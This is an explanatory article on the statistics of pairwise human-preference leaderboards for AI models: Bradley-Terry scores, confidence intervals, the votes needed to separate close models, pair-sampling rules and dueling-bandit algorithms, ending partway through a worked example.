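# Allocating human votes in pairwise comparisons of frontier AI models

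## How human votes rank models, and how many a close race needs

Human preference voting ranks AI models by having people pick which of two answers they prefer. It suits open-ended requests, such as a cover letter or advice on a quarrel, for which nobody can write an answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose it because people in a large crowd will not apply one grading scale consistently but can all compare two answers.

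Their platform is now the best-known leaderboard of this kind. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine open models and used 4,700 votes from one week. By 22 November 2026, the platform had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Even nine million votes are not enough to settle the ranking of the strongest models. These models are so close that raters would prefer the first to the tenth only about 54% of the time. An evaluator with a limited vote budget (the number of human judgments it can collect) therefore has to decide how to divide its votes among pairs of models.

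### From a prompt to a vote

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The site names the models only after the vote.

Arena does not count every vote. It drops conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that a filter added in September 2025 also removes users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These filters may explain why a model's vote count sometimes falls, as Claude Opus 4.6's did from 84,375 in the middle of November 2026 to 84,109 at the end of the month.

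Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chat sessions into battles partway through. It discards the vote if the user skips, so every vote kept from this source has a winner. The change brought in more votes and shifted the mix towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena also found that users in these battles favored the answer on the left, and favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. It now estimates both biases and removes them when it computes scores.

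### From votes to scores

The basic quantity is the win rate, the probability that a rater prefers one model's answer to another's, given a stated set of prompts and raters. The win rate may change if the prompts or raters change, even if the models stay the same.

An evaluator could estimate a separate win rate for every pair, but 427 models make 90,951 pairs. Spread evenly, Arena's nine million votes would come to about 100 per pair. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model one number, its Bradley-Terry score. The difference between two scores predicts the win rate between the two models. On Arena's scale, if model A leads model B by D points, then

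P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Arena points, the units used to rate the models, come from the Elo system for rating chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91%. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model would not change them.

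The scores are the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS first used the chess method, which adjusts two ratings after each game. It later switched to fitting all the votes together, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. Arena's *FAQ* gives another reason, that extra features are easy to add to the model. Arena uses such features for "style control", an adjustment for how an answer is presented. LMArena has published the code as *Arena-Rank*.

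Bradley-Terry can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A does well against C and B does badly against C, the fit places A above B. The method assumes that one score per model is enough, which rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Human preferences may contain such cycles. Chiang and colleagues answer that when the assumption fails, the fit still has a definite target, which is the set of scores that best predicts the votes. They add that a robust formula for the standard errors remains valid in large samples. But which scores predict best depends on how heavily the evaluator counts each pair, which is one reason that unequal sampling can change the scores.

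### The leaderboard in late November 2026

The scores Arena posted on 22 November match those in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The summary also gives the intervals and vote counts for the week of 23 to 29 November. The words in parentheses are the models' reasoning settings.

| Rank | Model | Score (Arena points) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
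| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
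| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

The top ten models now span 26 points. In early September they spanned only 15, according to IT之家, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1507 ±5 (27,189 votes) and Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1505 ±4 (72,099 votes). Fable 5's score has since moved by only three points, but it has dropped to sixth because newer models overtook it.

The figure after each ± sign gives a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected new votes many times and recomputed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes of the same kind would produce. The interval accounts for random variation in the sample of votes, but not for bias from an unrepresentative mix of prompts or from raters who reward flattery.

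The interval narrows slowly as votes accumulate. For a model in near-even battles against opponents whose scores are already well known, the margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives ±10 for Carbon's 4,255 votes, which matches the published figure, and a little over ±2 for Opus 4.6's 84,109 votes, compared with a published ±3. Uncertainty in the opponents' scores probably explains some of the difference.

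Carbon, the leader, has the least certain score in the top ten. Between the middle and the end of November, its vote count fell from 4,273 to 4,255, while Argon's rose by about 8,000. More votes for Argon won't settle which of the two is better as long as Carbon's score is known only to within ten points.

### What overlapping intervals mean

In November 2025 Arena began publishing two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's place in the list sorted by score. The rank spread is the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The worst possible place is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit.

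Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No model's interval lies wholly above that, so its best place is first. Three other models, Argon (1525), Neon (1520) and Muse Wonder (1518), have upper limits above 1517, so its worst place is fourth. Rank spreads are much wider further down, where scores are closer together. In Arena's mid-November table, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 24th with 3,995 votes and a score of 1485 ±10, and its rank spread runs from 9 to 50. IT之家 reported its rank that week as 24th, without the spread.

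Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A tie means only that this calculation has not separated the models, not that they are equally good. The calculation is cautious because it finds a model's worst rank by placing that model at the bottom of its interval and every rival at the top of its own, a combination of errors that rarely occurs.

Argon and Muse Wonder show the difference. Their intervals, 1515 to 1525 and 1506 to 1518, overlap by three points. But if the errors are independent, the margin for the gap between the two scores is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8 points, rather than the sum of the margins. The gap is 8 points, so it just passes the usual 5% test despite the overlap. The result is borderline because the published figures are rounded and scores from a single fit do not have fully independent errors. A proper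 test would use the fit's estimate of how the two errors vary together. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points with a margin of about 11, so Argon could still be the better model.

To claim that two models are equal, an evaluator must first decide what gap is too small to matter, say 3 points either way, and then collect enough votes for the whole interval around the estimated difference to fit inside that range. This usually takes more votes than finding a winner between two models that clearly differ.

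### How many votes a close race needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models, and every vote picks a winner. Statisticians plan such a test around two risks, false alarms and misses. A false alarm occurs when the test declares a difference between models that are equal. Statisticians conventionally limit the probability of this to 5%, counting errors in either direction. A miss occurs when the test fails to detect a real difference. The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power, and a common target is 80%.

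The required number of votes follows in a few steps. In n votes between nearly equal models, the winner's observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To keep false alarms at 5%, the observed share must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true win rate must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, 2.80 in all. Write δ for the distance between the true win rate and one half. Then δ must equal 2.80 × 0.5/√n, which rearranges to

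n ≈ 1.96 / δ².

(The 1.96 in this formula is 1.40 squared. Its resemblance to the 1.96 standard errors is a coincidence.)

| Gap in Arena points | Win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 30 | 54.3% | 1,060 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |

Small gaps require many votes because the number needed is proportional to 1/δ². Near an even match, halving the gap in points halves the distance from 50%. The standard error must then halve too, which takes four times as many votes because the error shrinks only with the square root of n. For gaps below about 50 points, the number of votes needed is approximately 947,000 divided by the square of the gap.

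The 7-point row corresponds to Carbon's published lead over Argon. Carbon has 4,255 votes across all its opponents, less than a quarter of the direct votes needed to reliably confirm a lead of that size. Indirect votes also provide less information about the lead. If the evaluator had only battles between each of the two models and the same third model, it would need about four times as many votes in total, because it must split the votes between two comparisons and the errors of both add up. It would need fewer extra votes if many earlier votes had already established the third model's score precisely.

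The table also assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance and tests once. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant lead would raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

### What ties cost

Real raters often decline to choose a winner. Arena offers a version of its leaderboard without ties, and in mid-November excluding them removed about a quarter of the leading models' votes. Opus 4.6 went from 84,375 votes to 64,350, and Argon from 20,779 to 15,792. Some older models lost closer to a third.

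A tie indicates how similar two answers seem, but it does not help show which model is ahead. If 24% of battles end in ties and the evaluator discards them, collecting the 9,500 decisive votes needed for a 10-point gap takes about 12,500 battles. The usual alternative is to count each tie as half a win for both models. In close races this requires the same number of battles, because the benefit of using every vote is offset by a win rate closer to 50%.

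Excluding ties changes the scores on the board. With ties included, the leader stood 25 points above Claude Opus 4.7, the model in eighth place. Without them, the lead was 31 points, and the leader's margin of error widened from ±10 to ±13. A 10-point lead on the main board therefore corresponds to roughly 12 points among decisive votes, which would take about 6,600 decisive votes, or 8,700 battles, to confirm. Using a published gap directly in the sample-size table somewhat overestimates the votes needed, but still gives the right order of magnitude.

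### How noisy the votes are

Votes also vary because people judge the same battle differently. Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared the crowd's votes with those of expert raters on the same battles. The crowd agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of them, and the experts agreed with one another on 79% to 90%, so careful reading would not remove a good part of the disagreement between crowd and experts.

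These figures describe models from before 2024. People may agree less often about the answers of today's leading models, which are much harder to tell apart. Voters can also disagree without either being wrong, because one may want a short answer and another may want the reasoning.

Still, the figures give a rough idea of how many extra votes rater error requires. The estimate assumes that every battle has a right answer and that raters miss it at random, independently of one another. If two raters agree on a share a of battles, an evaluator needs 1/(2a − 1) times as many votes as with perfect raters. At 90% agreement that is 25% more votes, and at 79% it is 72% more. The sample-size table already includes these extra votes, because it starts from the win rate among actual voters, including their errors. Better raters could reduce the number of votes needed by widening the gap in win rates.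 Whether that is worth the money depends on how much an expert vote costs and on whether the evaluator wants to measure experts' preferences or users' preferences.

### Four different questions

The number of votes an evaluator needs depends on what they want to find out. A company choosing between its current model and a proposed replacement has the simplest task, because it can use every vote to compare those two models.

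Finding the best model is harder, since the leader has to beat every serious rival. With nine rivals there are also nine chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the nine tests, and each test then needs about two thirds more votes for the same power. But the evaluator can rule out weak models with few votes. About 100 votes are enough to show that a model 100 points behind is weaker, and the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the gap is 100 points or 150.

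A buyer drawing up a shortlist wants the top k models, in any order. The number of votes needed depends on the score gap between the last model on the list and the first one left off. Taking the November scores at face value, second and third place are 8 points apart, so separating that pair would take about 15,000 decisive votes. Fifth and sixth place are 3 points apart, and separating them would take about 105,000. There is no clear top three in the published scores, because third and fourth place are tied at 1512. A buyer who can accept a shortlist of two or four instead of three may need far fewer votes.

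Ranking all the models takes the most votes, because every pair of neighbors must be separated, even in the middle of the table, where few people care about the order. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in sixth and seventh place, are one point apart. Confirming a lead that small would take about 947,000 decisive votes between those two models alone, roughly a tenth of all the votes Arena has collected since 2023.

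## Choosing pairs to make the whole leaderboard more precise

An evaluator who wants reliable scores for every model on a leaderboard has to choose which two models to show for each vote. The simplest policy is to pick pairs at random, and most researchers use it as the baseline for more sophisticated policies, which choose the pairs whose votes reduce uncertainty most. The measured reduction in votes needed ranges from about 5% to a little over 50%, depending on how far apart the models are in strength, whether new models keep being added, and whether the evaluator wants win rates or scores.

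### What one more vote teaches

Statisticians measure the value of a vote by its Fisher information, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* defines as how much a single observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Here, that quantity is the difference between two models' scores. The lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have is one divided by the total information, so doubling the information halves that minimum.

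In the Bradley-Terry model, one vote carries information p(1−p), where p is the win rate. Two effects combine to give this formula. A single vote has variance p(1−p), so votes are noisiest when the pair is even. But the win rate also responds most strongly to a change in the score difference when the pair is even, and the slope of that response is p(1−p) as well. Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, which leaves a single p(1−p). (The formula measures score differences in natural-log units, each worth about 174 Arena points.)

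An even pair therefore yields 0.25 units of information per vote, and a 90-10 pair yields 0.09. The evaluator needs almost three votes on the lopsided pair to learn as much about the score difference as from one vote on the even pair.

| Gap in Arena points | Win rate | Information per vote | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 26 | 53.7% | 0.249 | 99% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.230 | 92% |
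| 200 | 76.0% | 0.183 | 73% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.083 | 33% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 4% |

The 26-point row covers the top ten models of November 2026. Any two of them make an almost perfectly even pair, so the evaluator gains almost nothing by matching them more carefully. Pairing models of similar strength saves votes only when the leaderboard includes both strong and weak models.

### Direct and indirect comparisons

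Comparing two models only through a third takes about four times as many votes as comparing them directly. Suppose that A, B and C are equally strong and the evaluator has N votes for estimating the gap between A and B. If all N votes compare A with B, the information formula gives 0.25N, so the variance of the estimated gap is 4/N. If A and B each meet C in N/2 battles instead, the estimated gap between each of them and C has a variance of 8/N. The gap between A and B is the difference between these two estimates, so their variances add up to 16/N. A chain of k equal links needs k² times as many votes as a direct comparison.

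On a real leaderboard, many routes can link the same two models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives a general calculation that collects the information from all pairs in one matrix. Each battle adds p(1−p) to the entries for the two models involved. Once the evaluator fixes the scale's arbitrary zero point, inverting the matrix gives the variance of every gap, counting both direct and indirect votes.

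If ten models are nearly equal and the evaluator collects 100 votes on each of the 45 pairs, the 4,500 votes measure the gap between any two models as precisely as 500 votes on that pair alone would. The pair's own votes account for 100 of the 500, and indirect comparison through each of the other eight models adds the equivalent of another 50. In general, with m nearly equal models and votes spread evenly across all pairs, the full set of votes measures any one gap as precisely as 1/(m−1) as many votes on that pair alone would.

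Comparing two models therefore takes far more votes when many others are ranked at the same time. Measuring a 10-point gap takes 9,500 decisive votes if the two models meet head to head, about 86,000 on an evenly sampled board of ten close models, and about 940,000 on a board of 100. The votes on an evenly sampled board also measure every other gap equally well.

### Arena's 2024 sampling rule

Chiang and colleagues already concentrated votes on models of similar strength when they began to develop a formal rule for Arena. The rule is designed to estimate the win matrix, a table with a separate win rate for every pair. If the votes on a pair have standard deviation s and the pair has n votes so far, the standard error of its win rate is s/√n. One more vote would bring it down to s/√(n+1). The rule draws each pair with a probability proportional to that reduction, and so to the expected shrinkage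 of the pair's confidence interval:

P(pair) ∝ s/√n − s/√(n+1) ≈ s / (2n^1.5).

If two pairs have the same standard deviation s, one more vote would lower the standard error by 0.000496s for a pair with 100 votes and by 0.0000624s for a pair with 400 votes. The rule therefore draws the pair with 100 votes about eight times as often.

In practice, the rule mostly evens out the number of votes per pair, because the win rate affects its choices much less than the vote count does. If s is the standard deviation of an ordinary vote, it is 0.5 for an even pair and 0.3 for a 90-10 pair. At equal counts, the rule draws the even pair 1.7 times as often, but each extra vote lowers that pair's priority. In the long run, the even pair collects only about 23% more votes than the 90-10 pair.

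To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 past votes, then simulated new votes as if those scores were true. The rule cut the number of votes needed to estimate the win rates to a precision of 0.2 from 6,800 with random pairs to 4,400, a saving of 35%. It saved just under 5% when estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

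The second gain is small because a score draws on all of a model's battles. Each entry in the win matrix depends only on that pair's own votes, so a pair that random sampling neglects stays poorly measured until it gets more of them. The Bradley-Terry fit gets most of its information about the pair from other battles. On an evenly sampled board of 50 close models, a pair's own votes supply only 4% of the information about the gap between their scores, so giving a neglected pair more votes hardly improves the estimate.

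Both targets in the simulation are also coarse. On the scale of the fit, 0.3 is about 52 Arena points, twice the span of the November top ten. We can therefore learn from the simulation how quickly a rough ranking takes shape, but little about how to separate closely matched models at the top.

The rule also doesn't give priority to pairs with close scores, because its formula doesn't include a model's rank or the gap between two scores. The pair in first and second place is as likely to be selected as the pair in 300th and 301st if their vote counts and variances match. As the top two models accumulate direct votes, the rule selects that pair less often. Once the pair had the 9,500 votes needed to confirm a 10-point lead, the rule would select it about 900 times less often than a pair with 100 votes, whether or not the lead was settled.

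### Matching models of similar strength

Another approach pairs models of similar strength throughout. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes in two consumer apps, mostly in Joyland, an app for chatting with fictional characters. The app occasionally shows users answers from two or three anonymous models and asks them to pick the best. The paper analyzes 501,003 comparisons among 49 models, collected up to July 2025.

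A new model has no score, so the platform cannot yet say who its equals are. It finds out through placement matches, which work like a binary search:

1. The platform takes the full ranked list, or a narrower range if it has some information about the newcomer.
2. The newcomer plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the range.
3. If it wins more than it loses, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.
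4. The search stops when the win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three models remain. The newcomer's starting score comes from the last opponent's score and the win rate against it.

With 49 models this takes at most five or six rounds, but the resulting placement is rough. Wang and colleagues used ten battles per round in one of their tests. With that many, a newcomer 100 points stronger than its opponent would still lose most of the battles about 11% of the time, and would split them evenly, ending the search too early, another 16% of the time. Later votes can correct the score, so a bad placement delays an accurate score more than it harms the final one.

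After placement, the platform uses proximity sampling, which allows battles only between models whose scores lie within a chosen threshold of each other. If a model has too few neighbors within the threshold, the platform uses the nearest models available. It picks a first model, favoring those that have had few battles with at least one of their neighbors, and then an opponent from that model's neighbors, favoring those it has battled least. If there is a third model, its score must lie within the threshold of both.

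A narrow threshold makes each vote more informative, but it also means that the top and bottom of the board are connected only through long chains of comparisons, which makes the estimated gap between them less precise. If the threshold is so narrow that the board breaks into separate groups, the groups can't be compared, however many votes are collected. In a simulation with 100 models spread over 1,000 points, Wang and colleagues recovered the true scores best with a threshold of around 150 points.

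They also calculated the sum of the variances of all the scores for a similar leaderboard. Compared with random pairs, proximity sampling reduced this sum by 37.19% with 10,000 battles and by 31.65% with a million. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so an evaluator could match the precision of random sampling with roughly a third fewer votes.

Most of that gain comes from the width of the simulated board. Over a 1,000-point range, random pairs yield about 0.13 per vote on average, while pairs within 150 points yield about 0.24. On a board only 100 points wide, random pairs would average 0.247, so proximity sampling could hardly improve on them. Proximity sampling is a good way to avoid wasting votes on mismatches between frontier models and old ones, but it offers very little to an evaluator whose candidates are all strong.

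A replay of real votes showed a smaller reduction in the number of votes needed. Wang and colleagues took 1,093,875 decisive Arena votes on 129 models, used the first 20% to set initial scores, and added the rest in date order. Their baseline was Arena's historical, non-uniform mix of pairs. Proximity sampling reached a root-mean-square error of 3.07 points relative to the final scores after using 65.67% of the votes. The baseline needed just over 75% to reach 3.00 points. Proximity sampling therefore used about an eighth fewer votes, with a slightly larger error. The final scores came from the same pool of votes, so either method would have matched them exactly after using every vote. The comparison can't show how far the scores were from the models' true strength.

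In the replay, proximity sampling did worse than Arena's historical mix when the threshold was below about 250 points, because the remaining battles connected too few models. Requiring a minimum number of meetings with other models worsened the results further, because the data had too few close pairs to meet the requirement and the method filled the quota with lopsided ones.

### Choosing the vote that reduces total uncertainty

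The closeness of two models' scores is only a proxy for how useful a vote between them would be. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses the information matrix to choose pairs, applying two criteria from experimental design. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the variances of the models' scores. D-optimality maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region that plausibly contains all the scores together.

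D-optimality has a convenient form when the evaluator chooses one vote at a time. Let V be the current variance of the gap between two models, given every direct and indirect vote so far. One more vote on that pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1−p)V.

The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest p(1−p)V, which favors pairs whose outcome is hard to predict and whose score gap is still uncertain. A-optimality requires a longer calculation because a vote on one pair also makes the scores of other models connected to it more precise, and the criterion adds up those effects.

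D-optimality and Arena's 2024 rule can favor different pairs. Suppose that two established models of equal strength have 10,000 votes each against well-measured opponents, but only ten against each other. The variance of the gap between them is about 0.0008. A newcomer of similar strength has 100 votes, 20 of them against one of the established models, and the variance of that gap is about 0.04. Under D-optimality, a vote between the newcomer and that model is worth about 50 times as much as a vote between the established models. If individual votes vary equally in both pairs, Arena's rule would give the established pair nearly three times as much weight, because it has ten direct votes rather than 20. That is sensible for an evaluator who wants a table of separate win rates, but for estimating scores it uses votes on a gap that is already well known.

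Liu and colleagues report that their method yielded more information per battle and more reliable results than existing approaches, on both simulated and real data. They intend it for arenas that compare every pair or choose pairs at random. As with proximity sampling, the benefit should depend on how much the models differ in strength and how unevenly earlier votes have covered them. If all the models are close in strength and have similar vote counts, every pair has about the same p(1−p) and the same V, so a random choice is already nearly optimal.

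Both criteria also weight uncertainty at the bottom of the leaderboard as heavily as uncertainty at the top. An evaluator who cares only about the gap between first and second place would minimize the variance of that estimated gap, which for two nearly equal models means comparing them directly.

### Spreading votes over models and prompts

The methods so far choose only which models to compare. *UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also chooses the prompt, from a fixed list, and mainly aims to reduce bias from uneven selection. A model's apparent strength depends on the prompts it gets and the opponents it meets. When GPT-4o judged 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, scores based on a single prompt differed from the full result by more than 0.25 on average, on a scale where the average score is 1. Scores based on a single opponent differed by about 0.05.

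They also found 81 cycles in about 1.7 million Arena votes, where model A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Some of these cycles may be due to chance, because they included pairs with as few as 50 votes, and a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Still, a model's results depend somewhat on its opponents and a great deal on the prompts, which is the reason to cover both evenly.

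UniCBE gives every combination of two models and a prompt a priority, which is the product of three weights:

- The accuracy weight halves with each earlier meeting of the two models, and again with each earlier use of the prompt for either of them.
- The convergence weight is the standard error of the pair's win rate, so it is larger for pairs whose result is still uncertain.
- The scalability weight halves with every comparison that either model has already had.

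The method then picks the combination with the highest priority. The halving strongly favors even coverage. Other things being equal, a model with ten fewer comparisons than another has 1,024 times the scalability weight, so a new model is included in nearly every vote until it catches up.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with 15 models at a time on AlpacaEval, averaging the results across 10,000 runs. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts on all 84,525 combinations as the truth. UniCBE matched the accuracy of random sampling with over 17% fewer judgments when the average error in win rates was close to one percentage point. When they started with 11 models and added another every 2,000 judgments, the reduction rose to over 50%. Random sampling does badly in that setting because it keeps assigning judgments to models that already have plenty.

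Removing the accuracy weight hurt results the most, which supports the emphasis on even coverage. Choosing combinations at random in proportion to their priority, instead of always choosing the one with the highest priority, also lost much of the benefit.

The same experiments independently tested Arena's 2024 rule. It did slightly better than random sampling with GPT-4o as the judge, but no better with GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model whose preferences were noisier. Comparing every model with one fixed reference model, as AlpacaEval normally does, was far worse than random sampling when the set of models stayed the same.

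The headline savings were measured with models as judges. To test the method on human votes, Yuan and colleagues used at most about 700 votes per run from the published preferences for MT-Bench, a benchmark with answers from six models. UniCBE again did better than the alternatives, but the results fluctuated because there were so few votes. The method should suit a company that tests a changing set of models on its own list of prompts. Arena could adopt only part of it, since its visitors write the prompts.

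### What Arena does now

Arena's current policy is much simpler than any of these methods. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, each public model typically has the same chance of selection, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. The document gives no figure for how much more often those models appear. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must be between two public models.

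The reasons are partly statistical and partly about keeping visitors happy. LMArena explained in *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) that users had asked for frequent access to the best models and early access to the newest, and that extra battles help a new model's score settle. Replying to critics of its sampling that year, the company said that it shows the best models more often "to improve the user experience", whichever company made them. The formulas above leave this out, but it matters to a site that depends on volunteers. Visitors who keep getting weak answers may stop coming, and choosing pairs more efficiently would not make up for losing many votes.

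D-optimality and UniCBE would also assign extra battles to new models. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually collects more. At 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about ±22 points, enough to cover most of the top ten.

Giving the leaders extra battles concentrates votes where the ranking is closest and readers care most, which Arena's 2024 rule did not do. If the site draws the two models in a battle independently, doubling the leaders' chances relative to everyone else's roughly quadruples how often they meet each other, as long as they remain a small part of the pool. On the earlier figures, confirming a 10-point gap takes about 940,000 decisive votes on an evenly sampled board of 100 close models, but about 86,000 if only ten of them take part. No method of choosing pairs in this literature comes close to that 11-fold reduction. However, the models left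 out get less precise scores. Arena can also shrink the pool by retiring models, for example when a newer one in the same series arrives or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones.

When the Bradley-Terry model does not fit perfectly, pairs that are sampled more often have more influence on the scores, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Arena says it reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. The usual correction, inverse-probability weighting, works only if every pair has some chance of being selected. Strict proximity sampling never selects distant pairs, and UniCBE always selects the pair with the highest priority, so neither method, as it stands, can use this correction.

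Arena's practice can differ greatly from a rule based on precision. If Gemini 4 Carbon was still available for battles in late November, both D-optimality and UniCBE would have favored it over Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon gained votes and Carbon did not.

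## Finding the best model with dueling bandits

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best can stop testing weak models early and use the remaining votes to compare the few that might still be best. Researchers study this task as the dueling bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler plays several machines to find out which pays best. In the dueling version, the gambler sees only which of two machines did better.

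Yue, Broder and colleagues posed the problem in 2009 in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They had in mind search engines, which can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which method's results users click. In each round, an algorithm picks two of K options, observes which one wins, and uses the result to choose the next pair. Yue and colleagues assume that every pair has a fixed win rate and that the options have a true order from best to worst. Their algorithm keeps one candidate and compares it with all the others in turn. It drops any option that the candidate beats with enough confidence, and replaces the candidate with any option that beats it with enough confidence.

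### Showing good models or naming the best one

Yue and colleagues judge an algorithm by its regret, which measures how much users lose while it learns. In each round, they take the best option's win rate against each of the two displayed options and add up the amounts above 50%. If raters prefer the best model to one displayed model 54% of the time and to the other 60%, the round adds 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 to the regret. A round adds no regret only if the algorithm shows the best model against itself. This suits a search engine, because its users then get the best results, but an evaluator learns nothing from a vote between a model and itself.

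Evaluators usually need best-arm identification instead (an "arm" is an option). The goal is to identify the winner with few votes, even if raters see many poor answers. The evaluator can fix the vote budget and minimize the chance of choosing the wrong model, or fix the acceptable chance of error and minimize the votes. Arena also has some interest in low regret because it depends on volunteers.

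*Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (Saxena, Chen and Liu, 2021) measured the conflict between the two goals. It compared random pairs with Double Thompson Sampling, a low-regret algorithm described below, in 5,000 simulated studies for each set of conditions, with three or five options. Double Thompson Sampling showed the best option to almost every participant. But random pairs reached 80% average power with fewer participants, and Double Thompson Sampling raised more false alarms when all the options were equally good. A likely reason is that an option with bad luck early on gets too few further chances for its poor record to average out.

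The power figure covers all pairs of models, including pairs that don't include the best model, so it overstates the harm to an evaluator who only wants to find the best one. The false alarms are a problem for anyone who applies an ordinary significance test to votes from such an algorithm.

### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

The "best" model can mean different things. A Condorcet winner beats every other model head to head. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other models. A Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is a model's average win rate against all the others. In this invented example, each row gives one model's win rates:

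| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Models beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 52% | 52% | 3 | 52% |
| B | 48% | – | 70% | 80% | 2 | 66% |
| C | 48% | 30% | – | 60% | 1 | 46% |
| D | 48% | 20% | 40% | – | 0 | 36% |

A is the Condorcet winner, and therefore also the Copeland winner, but B has a much higher Borda score. If raters instead preferred D to A 52% of the time, no model would beat all the others, and A and B would tie as Copeland winners with two wins each. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) studies this case, because a Copeland winner exists even when there is no Condorcet winner.

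Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) argue for the Condorcet winner in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. They reason that users who choose directly between A and B prefer A, so it doesn't matter how the two do against C and D. This is convincing when a company is deciding whether to replace one model with another, but less so when the winner's leads are tiny. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) describe a case where one model beats every rival 50.1% of the time and the runner-up always beats every model except the winner. They concede that the Borda winner may be the better choice in that case. But the Borda score has the weakness of depending on which models are in the pool. Adding a few weak models that B beats easily would raise B's score without any change in B.

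If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the same AI model is best under all three definitions, because a model with a higher score has a higher win rate against every opponent. The definitions can give different results only when Bradley-Terry fails, for example because some AI models do unusually well against particular opponents.

### One round of Relative Upper Confidence Bound

The algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, Relative Upper Confidence Bound, uses optimistic estimates so that it doesn't give up on a model too soon. For each pair, it takes the share of battles that one model has won against the other and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

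upper bound = share of wins + √(α ln t / n).

Here n is the number of battles between the two models, t is the current round number, and α is a constant greater than 1/2. The bonus shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that three models, X, Y and Z, have had 100 battles per pair. X has won 56 against Y and 70 against Z, and Y has won 62 against Z. In round 301, with α = 0.51, the bonus is 0.17 for every pair.

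| Model | Upper bound against X | Upper bound against Y | Upper bound against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Y | 0.61 | – | 0.79 |
| Z | 0.47 | 0.55 | – |

The round then has four steps:

1. The algorithm keeps every model whose upper bounds are all at least 0.5, since it might still be the Condorcet winner. X and Y qualify. Z doesn't, because its upper bound against X is only 0.47.
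2. It picks a champion at random from the models it kept, say X.
3. It picks the challenger with the highest upper bound against X. Y has 0.61 and Z has 0.47, while X itself counts as 0.50, so Y is the challenger.
4. A rater votes on X against Y, and the algorithm updates the record.

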